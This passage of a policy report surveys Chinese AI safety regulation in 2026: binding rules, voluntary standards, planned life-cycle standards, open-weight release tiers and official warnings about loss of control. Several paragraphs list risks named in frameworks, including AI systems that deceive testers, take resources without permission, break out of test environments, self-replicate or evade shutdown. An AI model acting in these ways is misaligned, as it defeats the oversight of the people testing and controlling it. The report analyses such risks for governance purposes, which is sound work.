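None of this is a test for catastrophic risk. In June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule or recommended national standard that explicitly dealt with such risks. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons among the abilities of concern, but the evaluation it describes covers only cyberattacks. Shenzhen, where Tencent is based, requires an assessment of high-risk AI applications but doesn't specify which risks to assess.

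The 2023 measures also apply only to services for the public in mainland China. They don't cover a company's internal use of a model, which is where an AI system doing research might first escape control. The measures set no separate conditions for publishing a model's weights.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures (2023) | Binding | Registration, security assessment and content of public services |
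| Labelling measures (2025) | Binding | Marks on AI-generated material |
| Security standard for generative AI | Voluntary, but regulators rely on it | Test questions and training data |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (2026) | Guidance | Includes loss of control |
| Safety standards for the whole life cycle | Announced in November 2026 | Development through deployment |
| AI Law | In preparation, no date | Data, computing power, algorithms and key applications |

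### What the government plans

On 3 November 2026 the state planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, 凤凰网 reported. The current rules apply mainly when a company launches a public service. Standards that begin with development could fill that gap, for example by requiring tests before a company uses a powerful model internally.

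The announcement didn't include the standards or a timetable. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) cites a description of the plan as one of the most comprehensive efforts to deal with AI escaping human control. That description is premature because nobody has published the rules. The same agency had already promised on 31 July to speed up the AI Law, according to IT之家. The cabinet first put such a law on its annual legislative plan in 2023.

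Chinese officials may set separate rules for open-weight models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect three tiers. Companies could freely release models with basic abilities, while frontier models would first go through a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. The review could reduce the risk of irreversibly releasing a dangerous model. But if its main purpose is to keep valuable technology from foreigners, a dangerous model might still be available throughout China.

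The government has so far let the releases continue. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials didn't see an unacceptable risk in DeepSeek's V4, GLM-5.2 or K3, and notes that open models have spread Chinese technology around the world and improved the country's image. An attack that investigators traced to a Chinese open model might change officials' assessment.

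### Whether the warnings have changed anything

Official language about losing control of AI became much stronger in 2026. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes President Xi Jinping telling an AI conference in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

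The third version of the AI Safety Governance Framework followed in September. Its list of risks includes AI systems that take resources without permission, deceive their testers or break out of isolated test environments, according to 郑友德's *防范AI“失控”，中美如何合作* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that the framework also warns that AI development may show a "self-accelerating trend".

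*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), a November essay in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, went further, warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

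Party officials and researchers read Qiushi for signs of where policy is going, so the essay makes it safer for them to propose strict rules, though it doesn't bind any company. It is about global governance, and China also has a diplomatic interest in appearing responsible while American companies race ahead.

Despite the warnings, no binding rule yet requires companies to test for catastrophic risks. The September framework is guidance, and the November standards and the AI Law are still plans. Officials are also working on rules that would require AI agents to leave decisions to the user, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). Official pressure may partly explain the recent steps by Moonshot, Zhipu and ByteDance, since Chinese companies often adjust before a rule takes effect. Foreign customers and American accusations also gave them reasons to act.

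Regulators could act quickly, without waiting for the AI Law. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, points out that they could use the existing registration and safety assessments to address more severe risks. They could expand the assessment that public chatbots already need to test whether a model helps with biological weapons or tries to evade shutdown. They would have to require open models to pass before the developer publishes the weights.
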